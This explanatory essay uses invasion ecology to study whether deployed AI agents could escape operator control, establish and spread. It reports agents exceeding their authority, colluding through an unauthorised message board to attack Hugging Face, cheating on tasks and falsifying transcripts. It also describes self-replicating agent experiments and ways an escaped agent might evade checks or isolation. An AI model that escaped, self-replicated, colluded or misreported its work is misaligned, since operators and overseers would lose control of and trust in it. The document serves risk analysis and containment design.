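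The number of birds released was the strongest single factor, but the features of the location could together explain the most variation. For example, if the number released explained 10% of the variation and each of four location features explained 5%, location would explain 20% in total, twice as much as the number released. Choosing a good place could therefore help more than releasing extra birds.

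Choosing where to release a species helps only if people can recognise a good site. The American game programme mostly failed to recognise good sites, despite years of comparing climates.

Choosing the right species also matters, at least for insects. In an analysis that the National Academies cite, weed-control insects failed most often because they were poorly matched to the plant. Native enemies were a less frequent obstacle, preventing establishment in only two of 23 projects in another review. Specialists also seem to have some ability to predict which species will establish. Among insects released against other insects, the species tried first against a pest tended to establish more often than later ones. The first species may have kept out the rest, but the National Academies think it more likely that specialists began with the most promising ones.

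Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral (2021), in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, used a computer model to simulate arrivals that nobody had chosen. An island received either one or ten plants a year for 1,000 years, drawn at random from 100 foreign species. Across 480 simulations, only 28 species established beyond the place where they arrived. Almost four times as many did so with ten arrivals a year as with one. The successful species were well suited to the island's climate, while most of those that never spread were poorly suited to it.

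In this model, more arrivals probably help partly because they are more likely to include a suitable species. Someone who could identify that species in advance would need far fewer attempts.

#### When useful species need people

People mostly choose species for useful traits, which can help or hinder survival in the wild. Bradley (2012) notes that gardeners value plants that establish quickly and tolerate many climates, traits that can also help a plant spread outside the garden. *Domestic gardens play a dominant role in selecting alien species* (2019), a study of 3,794 plant species, suggests that horticulture favours traits that may promote invasion.

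Other useful traits make a species depend on people. A farmer wants grain that stays on the plant until harvest, but a wild plant has to scatter its seed. A game farm wants birds that breed readily in pens and accept food from a keeper, but neither trait helps a bird avoid predators. The Coturnix quail bred quickly in captivity but never established in the wild in the United States.

This distinction may partly explain why forage plants established much more often than food plants in Kazakhstan. Besides being sown over larger areas, forage plants often have to regrow with little care. Deliberate choice should therefore raise establishment rates only when the qualities people want also help the species survive without human help.

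### Looking after the newcomers

The ecologist Richard Mack argues that cultivation protects small plant populations from chance events. Gardeners and farmers water plants in dry years, remove competitors and control pests, so conditions vary less from year to year. In *Biotic invasions*, a review published in 2000, he and his colleagues write that cultivation and animal husbandry can sustain immigrant populations until they are "self-perpetuating and uncontrollable", which can happen without anyone intending it.

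Reducing variation can save a population even if average conditions stay the same. Suppose a plant population grows by 60% in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally common. The average yearly change is a gain of 10%, but yearly changes multiply, so a good year and a bad year leave 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of the original number. If a gardener evens out the conditions so that the population grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 10% in a bad one, the average is still a gain of 10%, but the two years leave 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times the original number.

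| 100 plants after ten years, half of them good | Good year | Bad year | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without care | × 1.6 | × 0.6 | 82 |
| With care | × 1.3 | × 0.9 | 219 |

Real care usually raises the average as well. In field experiments with four non-native plants in eastern Washington State, irrigation increased survival and the number of offspring per plant. But the amount of water a population needed to replace itself differed between species and between years, so a fixed watering routine would not have saved every population.

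Even with care, introduced plants can fail to establish. The National Academies describe commercial plantings that growers abandoned because native plants competed too strongly despite cultivation. In the Solomon Islands, native vines seem to have prevented introduced trees from establishing.

#### Planned introductions that failed

Many planned introductions fail even at sites that, as Vercken and colleagues note, people have chosen carefully. Choosing a good site improves the average conditions the newcomers face, but it doesn't water them in a drought or keep predators away. States released most of their junglefowl straight into the wild, for example, even where the climate seemed suitable. Failures like these are weak evidence against Mack's argument for the value of protection, because the animals had little of the continuing protection he describes.

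The argument also fits plants better than animals, because a shrub stays where the gardener can water it. Most of Kentucky's quail soon scattered. Fences and cages can keep animals from scattering, but a caged animal has not yet been introduced into the wild.

Care helps a population establish only if the population can eventually survive without it. If a species is held back mainly by being rare, protection gives it time to become common. But a species that can't replace its numbers unaided at any population size will last only as long as the protection does, like trout in a stocked lake. Cacao in West Africa, for example, comes from the Amazon Basin and has no natural resistance to a West African virus that insects carry from tree to tree. Growers can keep it only by controlling the insects and destroying infected trees, and decades of successful harvests have not made it less dependent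 on this care.

Accidental arrivals also sometimes benefit from care. A weed whose seeds arrive in a sack of grain may end up in a ploughed, fertilised field where the farmer removes many of its competitors. This could be one reason Czech contaminants did almost as well as stowaways and not much worse than escaped garden plants.

Nobody seems to have measured how much care contributes to the overall gap. That would require releasing the same species in the same numbers at similar sites, looking after only some of the populations, and then withdrawing the care to see which populations persist. The irrigation experiments come closest, but they measured survival and reproduction over single seasons. Care probably helps cultivated plants, but the evidence that it leads to lasting establishment is much weaker than the evidence that numbers and place do.

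### Which rates can be compared

The table brings together the main cases. "Unknown" means that nobody has a usable figure for the whole group.

| Case | Purpose | Number released | Care | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand birds | Mainly eating insect pests | Hundreds of some species | On the voyage; some protection afterwards | Species introduced | 28% |
| American game-bird programme | Hunting | About 14,000 per kind | Little after most releases | Kinds released | 29% |
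| Translocated native game | Restoring populations | Varied | Varied | Translocations | 86% |
| Ornamental plants in the United States | Gardens | Unknown, probably large | Watering, weeding, replanting | Species on sale | 41% |
| Insects against insects | Pest control | Varied, sometimes over 30,000 | Usually rearing before release | Introductions to a country | 33% |
| Insects against weeds | Weed control | Varied, about 200 at a time in one programme | Rearing, then placing on the weed | Introductions to a country | 63% |
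| Ants in cargo, United States | None | Unknown, probably small | None | Species intercepted | 12% |
| Ants in cargo, New Zealand | None | Unknown, probably small | None | Species intercepted | 26% |
| Czech plants, released | Forestry, landscaping, beekeeping | Unknown | Planting or sowing | Species found in the wild | 45% |
| Czech plants, escaped | Mostly gardens | Unknown | Cultivation before escape | Species found in the wild | 26% |
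| Czech plants, contaminants | None | Unknown | Sometimes the crop's | Species found in the wild | 17% |
| Czech plants, stowaways | None | Unknown | None | Species found in the wild | 20% |
| Marine species in Europe | Mostly none | Unknown | Mostly none | Species detected | 76% |

The four Czech rates make the fairest comparison between deliberate and accidental routes because they come from one country and share a starting point, although the kinds of plant differed between routes. Comparing insects released for pest control with ants in cargo is less exact because those rates have different starting points.

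The rates for New Zealand's birds and the American game birds are also reasonably comparable, since both are shares of the kinds of bird that people released. Both sets of introductions were deliberate, so comparing them can help judge methods of selection but can't show whether intent helps. The ornamental-plant and marine rates are not comparable with any other row, because the first starts from sale and the second leaves out most failures.

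In the Czech and insect comparisons, deliberately introduced species established at about 1.3 to 5 times the rate of accidental arrivals. The lowest ratios come from comparing escaped plants with stowaways, and from comparing insects released to control other insects with New Zealand's ants. The highest comes from comparing insects released to control weeds with American ants.

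## Whether a deployed AI agent resembles a cultivated plant or a released animal

An AI agent usually relies on a language model to choose its next action and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its operator, a company or a private user, provides or pays for the computers, decides what the agent may do and can normally switch it off. An agent in this position resembles a garden shrub more than a released pheasant. Establishment rates for released animals are measured from release, which is a later step than ordinary AI deployment because a deployed agent is normally still under its operator's control.

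### Matching the steps

| Step | Species | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | Alive in a garden, farm or cage | Running for an operator who pays for it and can stop it |
| Introduced | Found in the wild, whether or not it lasts | Acting outside what its operator authorised |
| Casual | Disappears unless more individuals arrive | Stops once someone intervenes or its resources run out |
| Established | Sustains its own population | Keeps running and renewing itself without an operator's support |
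| Invasive | Established and spreading widely | Established and spreading to many more computers |

Commercial adoption belongs in the first row. A company that runs a million agents pays for them continuously, much as an agency restocks a lake, and the agents stop if the company stops paying. The number of agents therefore measures demand and provides little evidence of whether they could persist unaided.

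Harm isn't in the table because it can happen at any step. An agent that deletes a hospital's records does damage even if its operator switches it off an hour later, while a forgotten program could run for years on an idle server and harm nobody. Deployed agents could therefore do a lot of harm even if very few establish.

Escape is the hardest step to match to AI agents. An escaped garden plant grows outside the garden, but an agent that exceeds its authority is usually still running on its operator's account. It is more like a cow that the farmer can still fetch back after it breaks through a fence. To establish, an agent would have to run on computers that its operator doesn't control and keep obtaining computing power. That is difficult if the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access. It is easier if the developer has published the model's weights,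 the numbers that define a trained model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy.

An established agent would still need chips and electricity that people supply, just as many established animals and weeds depend on farms and cities without anyone wanting them there. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how domestic species become feral, distinguishes feral populations from domestic ones by whether people have stopped intentionally helping them reproduce. By that standard, an agent running on stolen computing time could establish even though it would stop running in a power cut.

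Someone could also release an agent deliberately, by giving it money, telling it to copy itself and giving up any means of stopping it. That would be equivalent to releasing an animal, but companies don't do this when they sell an agent to customers.

### The 2026 exchange over domesticated AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, compared dangerous AI agents to an invasive species in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and argued that competition would favour selfish systems. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry disagreed in *The Selfish Machine*. They thought people were domesticating AI, though they accepted that superintelligent systems "going feral" could be gravely dangerous.

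In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels returned to the subject in *PNAS*. In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone designing them in Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

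The trio doubt that AI will stay in the breeder scenario. They argue, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that farmers selected animals for traits that did not weaken human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. They add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They therefore want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

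Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. In a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he explains that people still decide which systems to copy and which to discard, and they mostly want obedient, helpful ones. This holds even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, because its designers chose the coding tests that determine which versions are used to create new ones. He adds that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control than before.

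The trio had objected that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many users do the selecting, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from many independent breeders. Someone who breeds an AI for fraud may do harm, but still chooses its traits deliberately.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. In the terms used here, such a copy has at most been introduced, and the experiments don't show that it could last.

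The two sides partly agree. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far did not evolve. They mainly disagree about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

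### What domestic species suggest

Boudry defines domestication by control over reproduction, so he regards house cats, which mostly choose their own mates, as only partly domesticated (Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* sets out this view). Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject that criterion, partly because between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. They call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment that people have made. Control and dependence are separate questions, and animals and crops exist in all four combinations:

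| | Needs a human-made environment | Can live without one |
|---|---|---|
| **People control its reproduction** | Broiler chickens, cultivated maize | Farmed foxes, domestic horses |
| **People don't control its reproduction** | Street dogs, most free-living cats | Dingoes, cats in Australian deserts |

Today's commercial agents belong in the top row, as Boudry says, but his argument concerns who controls them now and doesn't cover what would happen if that control failed. An escaped broiler chicken would probably leave no descendants, whereas an escaped farmed fox might do well. An agent that escaped and kept itself running on stolen computing time would belong with the street dogs, because it would be beyond anyone's control but still dependent on things that people build.

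Gering and colleagues list pigs, goats, sheep, cattle, rabbits, camels and chickens among the many domestic animals that have gone feral. Free-living pigs alone cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States. These animals went feral despite thousands of years of breeding for docility. Greater intelligence doesn't explain their escape, because domestication shrank the brains of many species, and brain size has not recovered in most feral populations studied.

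Animals often went feral because a keeper lost them or let them go. About a century ago, for example, people released pigs in the Galápagos as a reserve of meat. This pattern weakens Boudry's argument about many breeders. Dividing control among thousands of people may well prevent them all from breeding the same selfish AI, but it also lets one careless or malicious person cause an escape.

Boudry also observes that dog breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. This offers limited reassurance about AI agents, because most dogs now live outside direct human control.

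The strongest point on Boudry's side is that feral animals descend from wild ancestors that fed and bred without people. American mink have gone feral, but people began farming them only about 80 years ago, so they had little time to lose those abilities. Crops can also regain wild traits by crossing with wild relatives, which is how some weedy rice in Southeast Asia recovered the ability to scatter its seed. AI has no wild ancestors, and its nearest wild relatives are probably computer viruses, which already spread without permission. An agent might borrow their methods, but Boudry notes that defenders have fought such viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

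An agent has no wild ancestors, so its ability to survive alone would have to come from its training and tools. Companies want agents that can write code, find security flaws and work for long periods without supervision, and an agent would need much the same skills to obtain computing power and keep copies of itself running. On this point the trio have the better argument. Chess programs stayed easy to control partly because playing chess well doesn't help a program copy itself.

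Establishment doesn't require a desire to escape, though Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't by itself give an agent one. Kudzu spreads without wanting anything, and the rabies virus, one of the trio's examples, manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. A user's instruction or a badly specified task might be enough to start an agent copying itself.

Whether a population can survive without people also depends on where it lives. In a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, cameras running over 4,000 nights recorded cats only at farms still in use. In Australia, where cats have fewer natural competitors, they sustain themselves even in remote desert. Similarly, an AI agent that quickly fails on a well-defended network might last much longer on neglected computers, so test results from one setting may not apply to another.

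### Invasive mammals as a reference class

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects several for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. One is the arrival of a newly capable species, which includes the extinction of large animals soon after humans reached their lands and the effect of invasive mammals on extinctions of island birds.

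For this class, his estimates of the share of species that such a newcomer drives extinct within fifty years ranged from 0 to 67%. The weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69%, about thirteen times the weighted geometric mean (0.524%), which is less affected by very high values. Across all his reference classes, he put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise" and warns that biological extinctions may have different causes from any caused by AGI.

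The island birds measure harm after establishment. The mammals in the comparison were already living on the islands, and those that died out soon after landing left no extinctions to count. An estimate that starts with an agent's escape would also have to include the chance that it establishes:

chance of harm after escape = chance of establishing × chance of harm once established

This formula leaves out harm that an agent does before establishing, but it shows how much the chance of establishing can matter. Suppose an established newcomer has a 6% chance of causing some disaster. If 79% of introductions establish, as in Jeschke's worldwide records for mammals, the chance of disaster per introduction is 4.7%, so ignoring the chance of establishing makes little difference. If only one escape in a thousand leads to establishment, the chance of disaster per escape is 0.006%. We can't tell from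 Freitas-Groff's figures which case is closer to AI, and he didn't design them for that purpose.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a better precedent for the missing step. Companies design them for a purpose and sell them widely, and farmers tend them. In 1993 Williamson applied the tens rule to modified organisms. He expected most to have little ecological effect and a few to do damage, and he thought field trials and monitoring were justified. Other ecologists later called the escape of inserted genes "a virtual certainty".

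Ellstrand (2018), in *"Born to Run"?*, checked that prediction after more than two decades of commercial planting. He reviewed 14 documented cases, which together covered more than a thousand populations of modified plants growing without human care. Whether a crop persisted depended heavily on its biology:

| Modified crop | Persistent populations outside cultivation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
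| Oilseed rape (canola) | Yes | Small seeds, some of which fall before harvest |
| Alfalfa | Yes | Small seeds that fall easily |
| Creeping bentgrass | Yes | Tiny seeds, little changed by domestication |
| Cotton | Yes | Fuzzy seeds that spill from vehicles |
| Papaya | Yes | Birds or people spread the seeds |
| Maize | No, only short-lived stray plants | Large seeds that stay on the plant |
| Soybean | No | Large seeds that stay on the plant |
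| Squash | No | Large seeds that stay in the fruit |
| Sugar beet | No | Farmers harvest it before it sets seed |

Five of these nine crops (56%) formed persistent populations, far more than the tens rule predicts. But Ellstrand counts a roadside population as persistent even if passing trucks keep replenishing it with spilled seed. Such a population is casual, so the share of crops that established could be lower.

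Maize and soybean are among the most widely planted modified crops, but planting them in enormous numbers didn't make up for their inability to live unaided. Stray maize does sometimes grow outside fields, but *Spread of volunteer and feral maize plants in Central Europe* explains that this is only an early step toward ecological harm.

#### Spilled seed or self-sustaining populations?

Canola shows how hard it is to tell whether an escaped crop has established. *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.* (Travers, Bishop and Sagers, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of roadsides across North Dakota that repeated one from 2010. Canola was growing at 42% of 623 sites, down from 45% in 2010. The number of plants had fallen by almost half, from 18,960 to 9,884, although farmers were growing about 26% more canola. A severe drought may explain the drop.

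Some of the evidence suggests that the plants grow from spilled seed. They were densest along transport routes, and the most common type of herbicide resistance had changed, apparently because farmers had switched varieties. Other findings suggest that some populations sustain themselves. About 24% of the sampled plants had no detectable inserted gene, although nearly all the canola on farms is modified. The researchers also found more plants than before in remote places. So some of the roadside populations may have established, while others depend on seed spilled from passing trucks.

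Oilseed rape can sustain itself on disturbed ground but not in undisturbed natural habitats, according to the European regulators' *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape MON 94100*. Its seeds survive in soil for years, which makes it hard to remove. *Limits of Concern* predicts that feral oilseed rape will persist for 20 years or more, whereas growers can remove maize once they stop planting it.

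#### When control helps the escaped plant

Genetically engineered creeping bentgrass, a lawn and golf-course grass, escaped from field trials in Oregon before regulators had approved it for general use. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* reports that the inserted gene was still present in the area 13 years after the production fields were gone. In a 2006 survey, 62% of the bentgrass plants tested carried the gene, despite a programme to reduce its spread.

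The gene protects the grass from glyphosate, a common weedkiller. Until 2017, glyphosate was the only herbicide that US regulators allowed in irrigation canals, where the grass became a significant weed. Spraying glyphosate there would kill ordinary grass and spare the modified kind. The trio similarly warn that imperfect controls would favour AI that evades them. But only a minority of Ellstrand's 14 cases caused problems, and farmers could usually use other, less convenient herbicides.

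The crop records suggest asking whether an agent could keep running without human help before asking how many copies are in use. They also suggest that designers can make survival outside cultivation less likely. *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties* describes an experiment with "TM" constructs, which pair a useful gene with one that handicaps the plant in the wild. The inserted genes persisted less well in hybrids that carried these constructs. A developer could create a similar dependence by keeping a model's weights on its own servers and requiring each agent to renew its permission to run every few hours. An escaped agent would then stop unless it could obtain another model or get around the check.

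## How the number of AI agents could matter

Genetically modified maize and soybean never established wild populations despite huge plantings, whereas wider sales seem to have helped garden plants establish. Large numbers help only if a population has some chance of surviving on its own. The effect of deploying many AI agents therefore depends partly on what a single agent can do, and also on whether agents can achieve more together than alone.

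### How many agents there are

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for managing agents, between May and November 2026. This figure covers only one company's service, and some registered agents may be idle. Groups that work on a single task are much smaller. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow.

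Propagule pressure counts only introduced individuals, and almost all of these agents are the equivalent of species that have been imported but not introduced. As an invented example, suppose one agent in a million goes beyond its operator's authority each year, and each of those has an independent 2% chance of founding a lasting population. Then 5 million deployed agents would produce 5 introductions a year, which the propagule pressure formula converts to a 10% chance of establishment. With 50 million agents, there would be 50 introductions and a 64% chance.

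### Copies of one model are not independent trials

The 64% figure is right only if the 50 agents succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so an obstacle that stops one copy will often stop them all, and a method that works for one will often work for the rest. The table compares two extremes for 1,000 copies, each with an average 0.1% chance of establishing.

| How the copies behave | Chance that at least one establishes | Number that establish if any do |
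|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually one or two |
| All succeed or all fail | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The average number of successes is one in both rows. If the copies all succeed or fail together, the formula greatly overestimates the chance that at least one establishes, but underestimates the chance that many do at once.

Dependence also makes a good safety record less reassuring. If a million independent runs pass without an escape, the chance of escape per run is probably below three in a million. But if every copy would escape in the same unusual situation, and that situation never came up, the million runs are weak evidence about the risk.

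Real copies fall between these extremes, since they receive different tasks, tools and permissions. The best evidence comes from an attack by OpenAI agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

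Circumstances affected which agents started looking for ways to cheat, as those agents had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They were also reading one another's messages, so their shared weights explain only part of this agreement.

Using models from several companies reduces the dependence between agents' errors less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had been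 independent.

### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, modelled when a population of misaligned agents (those pursuing goals their operators did not intend) would keep growing. They count an agent as a member only if it is running and can help add others, so copied files alone don't count. New members can be new copies or agents that were already running and then joined.

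#### Without cooperation

In the simplest version, every agent makes its own attempt to add agents in each period. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *k* the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds, and *m* the share of agents lost per period. A population of *N* agents then gains *Nkq* and loses *Nm* on average, so

change per period = *N*(*kq* − *m*)

The population grows only if *kq* is greater than *m*, so *q* must be greater than *m*/*k*. With invented values of *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the chance of success must exceed 0.2. If it is 0.15, ten agents gain 0.75 and lose one per period on average, while ten million gain 750,000 and lose a million. Both populations shrink by 2.5% per period.

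A large population therefore doesn't grow just because it is large, but it does take longer to disappear. After 100 periods, the population that began at ten million would still number about 800,000. An observer could mistake it for an established population, as with the trout that remain in a lake after stocking stops.

The same condition determines whether the number of escapes matters in the propagule pressure formula. Below the threshold, every agent's line of descendants eventually dies out, so *e*, the chance that one individual founds a lasting line, is zero, and the formula gives zero for any *N*. Above the threshold, *e* is positive and more escapes make establishment more likely. Crawley and Tanaka work with averages, so their equation doesn't account for the chance that a small but growing population dies out through bad luck.

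#### With cooperation

In the second version, the agents make one joint attempt per period, sharing the work and their discoveries. The chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with the size of the group, and a success adds *k* agents for each existing member. Growth now requires *p*(*N*) to exceed *m*/*k*.

Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so extra agents help, but by less and less. If a tested group of *N*₀ agents succeeds with probability *p*₀, then

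*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how much cooperation helps. Suppose ten agents have a 15% chance of success and *b* = 0.05. With the same *k* and *m* as before, the results are:

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Added per 100 agents | Lost per 100 agents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0% | 7.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 17.9% | 8.9 | 10 | −1.1 |
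| 34 | 20.0% | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 24.2% | 12.1 | 10 | +2.1 |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 16.2 | 10 | +6.2 |

Groups smaller than about 34 shrink and larger ones grow, though the individual agents are no more capable in one than in the other. This is a strong Allee effect. The paper's formula for the threshold gives the same answer:

threshold = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *m*/*k*)]^(1/*b*) = 10 × (0.85/0.80)^20 ≈ 34

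Crawley and Tanaka's own illustration has a higher threshold, of about 463 agents. A laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that a population that small would shrink, but a population above the threshold would grow.

#### What the model assumes

The threshold depends on several simplifications:

- The population loses the same share of its members however large it is. In reality, a large group may be easier to notice, which would raise its losses and the threshold.
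- Computing power, login credentials and other resources never run short. Growth above the threshold therefore never stops in the model, whereas a real population would eventually run out of machines.
- A successful joint attempt benefits the whole group in proportion to its size.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the group grows.
- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents.

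Crawley and Tanaka test the last assumption in an appendix. If work rises more slowly than the number of agents, the threshold in their example can increase from 463 to about 1,700. If coordination problems eventually reduce the total work done, the population might grow only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents. A bottleneck, such as a single agent that must check every result, could prevent growth at any size.

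There is little evidence on the value of *b* for agents. OpenAI has published success rates for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark, and Crawley and Tanaka's fits to these results give values between 0.025 and 0.069. In the example with ten agents, this range would put the threshold between about 24 and 113. The benchmark does not test whether agents can add others to a population. Each fit also uses only three points, so the curves could be badly wrong for groups of thousands.

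A population can also grow in the model without becoming established. A group that recruits agents already running for other operators would count as growing, but each recruit would stop running if its operator stopped paying. Such a population could become large and do serious harm while depending entirely on people who never meant to support it.

### Whether any agents have sustained themselves

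The documented incidents of 2026 show agents acting outside their authority, sometimes in large groups, but none shows a population sustaining itself without an operator. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the cooperation in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they probably couldn't have reached alone. But OpenAI maintained this population. The number of agents on the message board rose when OpenAI launched more of them, and activity fell as their runs ended. The agents' main aim was also to cheat on a test rather than to keep running.

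OpenAI later reported other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This figure counts warnings and does not show how long any agent lasted.

#### Agents that tried to pay their way

An agent could sustain itself legally by earning enough to pay for its computing. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Each had a fixed budget and would stop if its money ran out. The researchers created the agents' accounts and repaired failures, but otherwise mostly let the agents decide what to do.

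The agents earned only a little outside income. One of them, samiopenlife, reports in its blog post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* that it made $50 against costs of $2,370, or about 2% of what it spent. Websites suspended its accounts, and every bid it made on one job market failed. This agent was still far from being able to support itself without its keepers.

#### Laboratory experiments

An agent running on stolen computing time would not need an income. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to spread and runs them on the machines it takes over. Because it supplied its own computing power, it is the closest thing yet to a self-sustaining population. But researchers built and started it, and Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that they confined it to an isolated network of 33 machines for runs of about seven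 days. Like the leaf beetles that Williams and colleagues released onto watered plants, the virus grew for a short time under favourable conditions.

Another study tested whether agents could break into computers and copy themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers calculated that one model could produce 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but they called this an upper limit. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. The experiment provides evidence about additions in Crawley and Tanaka's model, but not about losses.

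A cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case in which anyone had done this outside a laboratory with an AI model running locally. Similarly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR, an independent evaluator, expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, so this judgement may already be out of date.

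#### Cases that nobody has noticed

Records of agent incidents are incomplete, like records of accidentally introduced species. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching public websites for messages left by agents. Most finds were small, much of the material lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company.

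Brief escapes are probably the easiest to miss, just as biologists rarely record a marine species that dies out within weeks. A population that kept growing would leave more traces, so the lack of any confirmed case is some evidence that no population has become large. It is weaker evidence that there are no small populations, because agents can conceal what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

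### Testing larger groups gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose *population pacing*, in which a developer would run progressively larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measure how their success at hacking or copying themselves changes with group size. The developer would also measure how many agents the captured resources could support and how quickly defenders shut agents down. It would estimate the threshold size a group needs to grow, then keep deployed groups below it. It would repeat the tests for each new model, since the threshold is lower for more capable agents.

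The proposal addresses a gap in published testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together, but the largest group in its published multi-agent results on security tasks had 16. Even if the model's equations are wrong, tests of 16 agents are a poor basis for assuming that 10,000 will behave safely.

The tests carry some risk, because a group large enough to reveal the threshold might also be large enough to escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Developers could reduce the risk by stopping well short of the predicted threshold, but the prediction would then be less certain.

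It may also be hard to decide which agents to count. The 50 million agents in Microsoft's service belong to many organisations and mostly have no reason or means to work together, so they are not one population of 50 million. In OpenAI's test, the relevant number was the 1,200 agents that found the message board, not the tens of thousands that the company launched. Preventing communication could therefore be as useful as limiting numbers. In the example with a threshold of 34, if a thousand agents were split into 50 isolated groups of 20, every group would shrink. This would work only if the groups stayed isolated, and in OpenAI's test the isolation failed.

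### How quickly defenders can remove agents

In the model, a modest increase in losses can stop the number of agents from growing. The next table uses the same invented example and changes only the share of agents lost per period.

| Share lost per period | Chance of success needed | Agents needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Fewer than 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 34 |
| 20% | 40% | About 10,600 |
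| 30% | 60% | About 35 million |
| 50% or more | 100% or more | No number is enough |

Doubling the losses from 10% to 20% raises the threshold about 300-fold, because the benefit of cooperation grows slowly with the number of agents when *b* is 0.05. If *b* were 0.3, the same change would raise the threshold only from about 12 agents to 32.

Speed also matters, because *m* is the share of agents lost per attempt. If defenders remove 10% of agents a day and an attempt takes a day, *m* is 10%. If agents can finish an attempt in half a day, *m* falls to about 5%, and even ten agents would grow in number. As agents get faster, defenders have to remove them faster to keep the threshold where it is.

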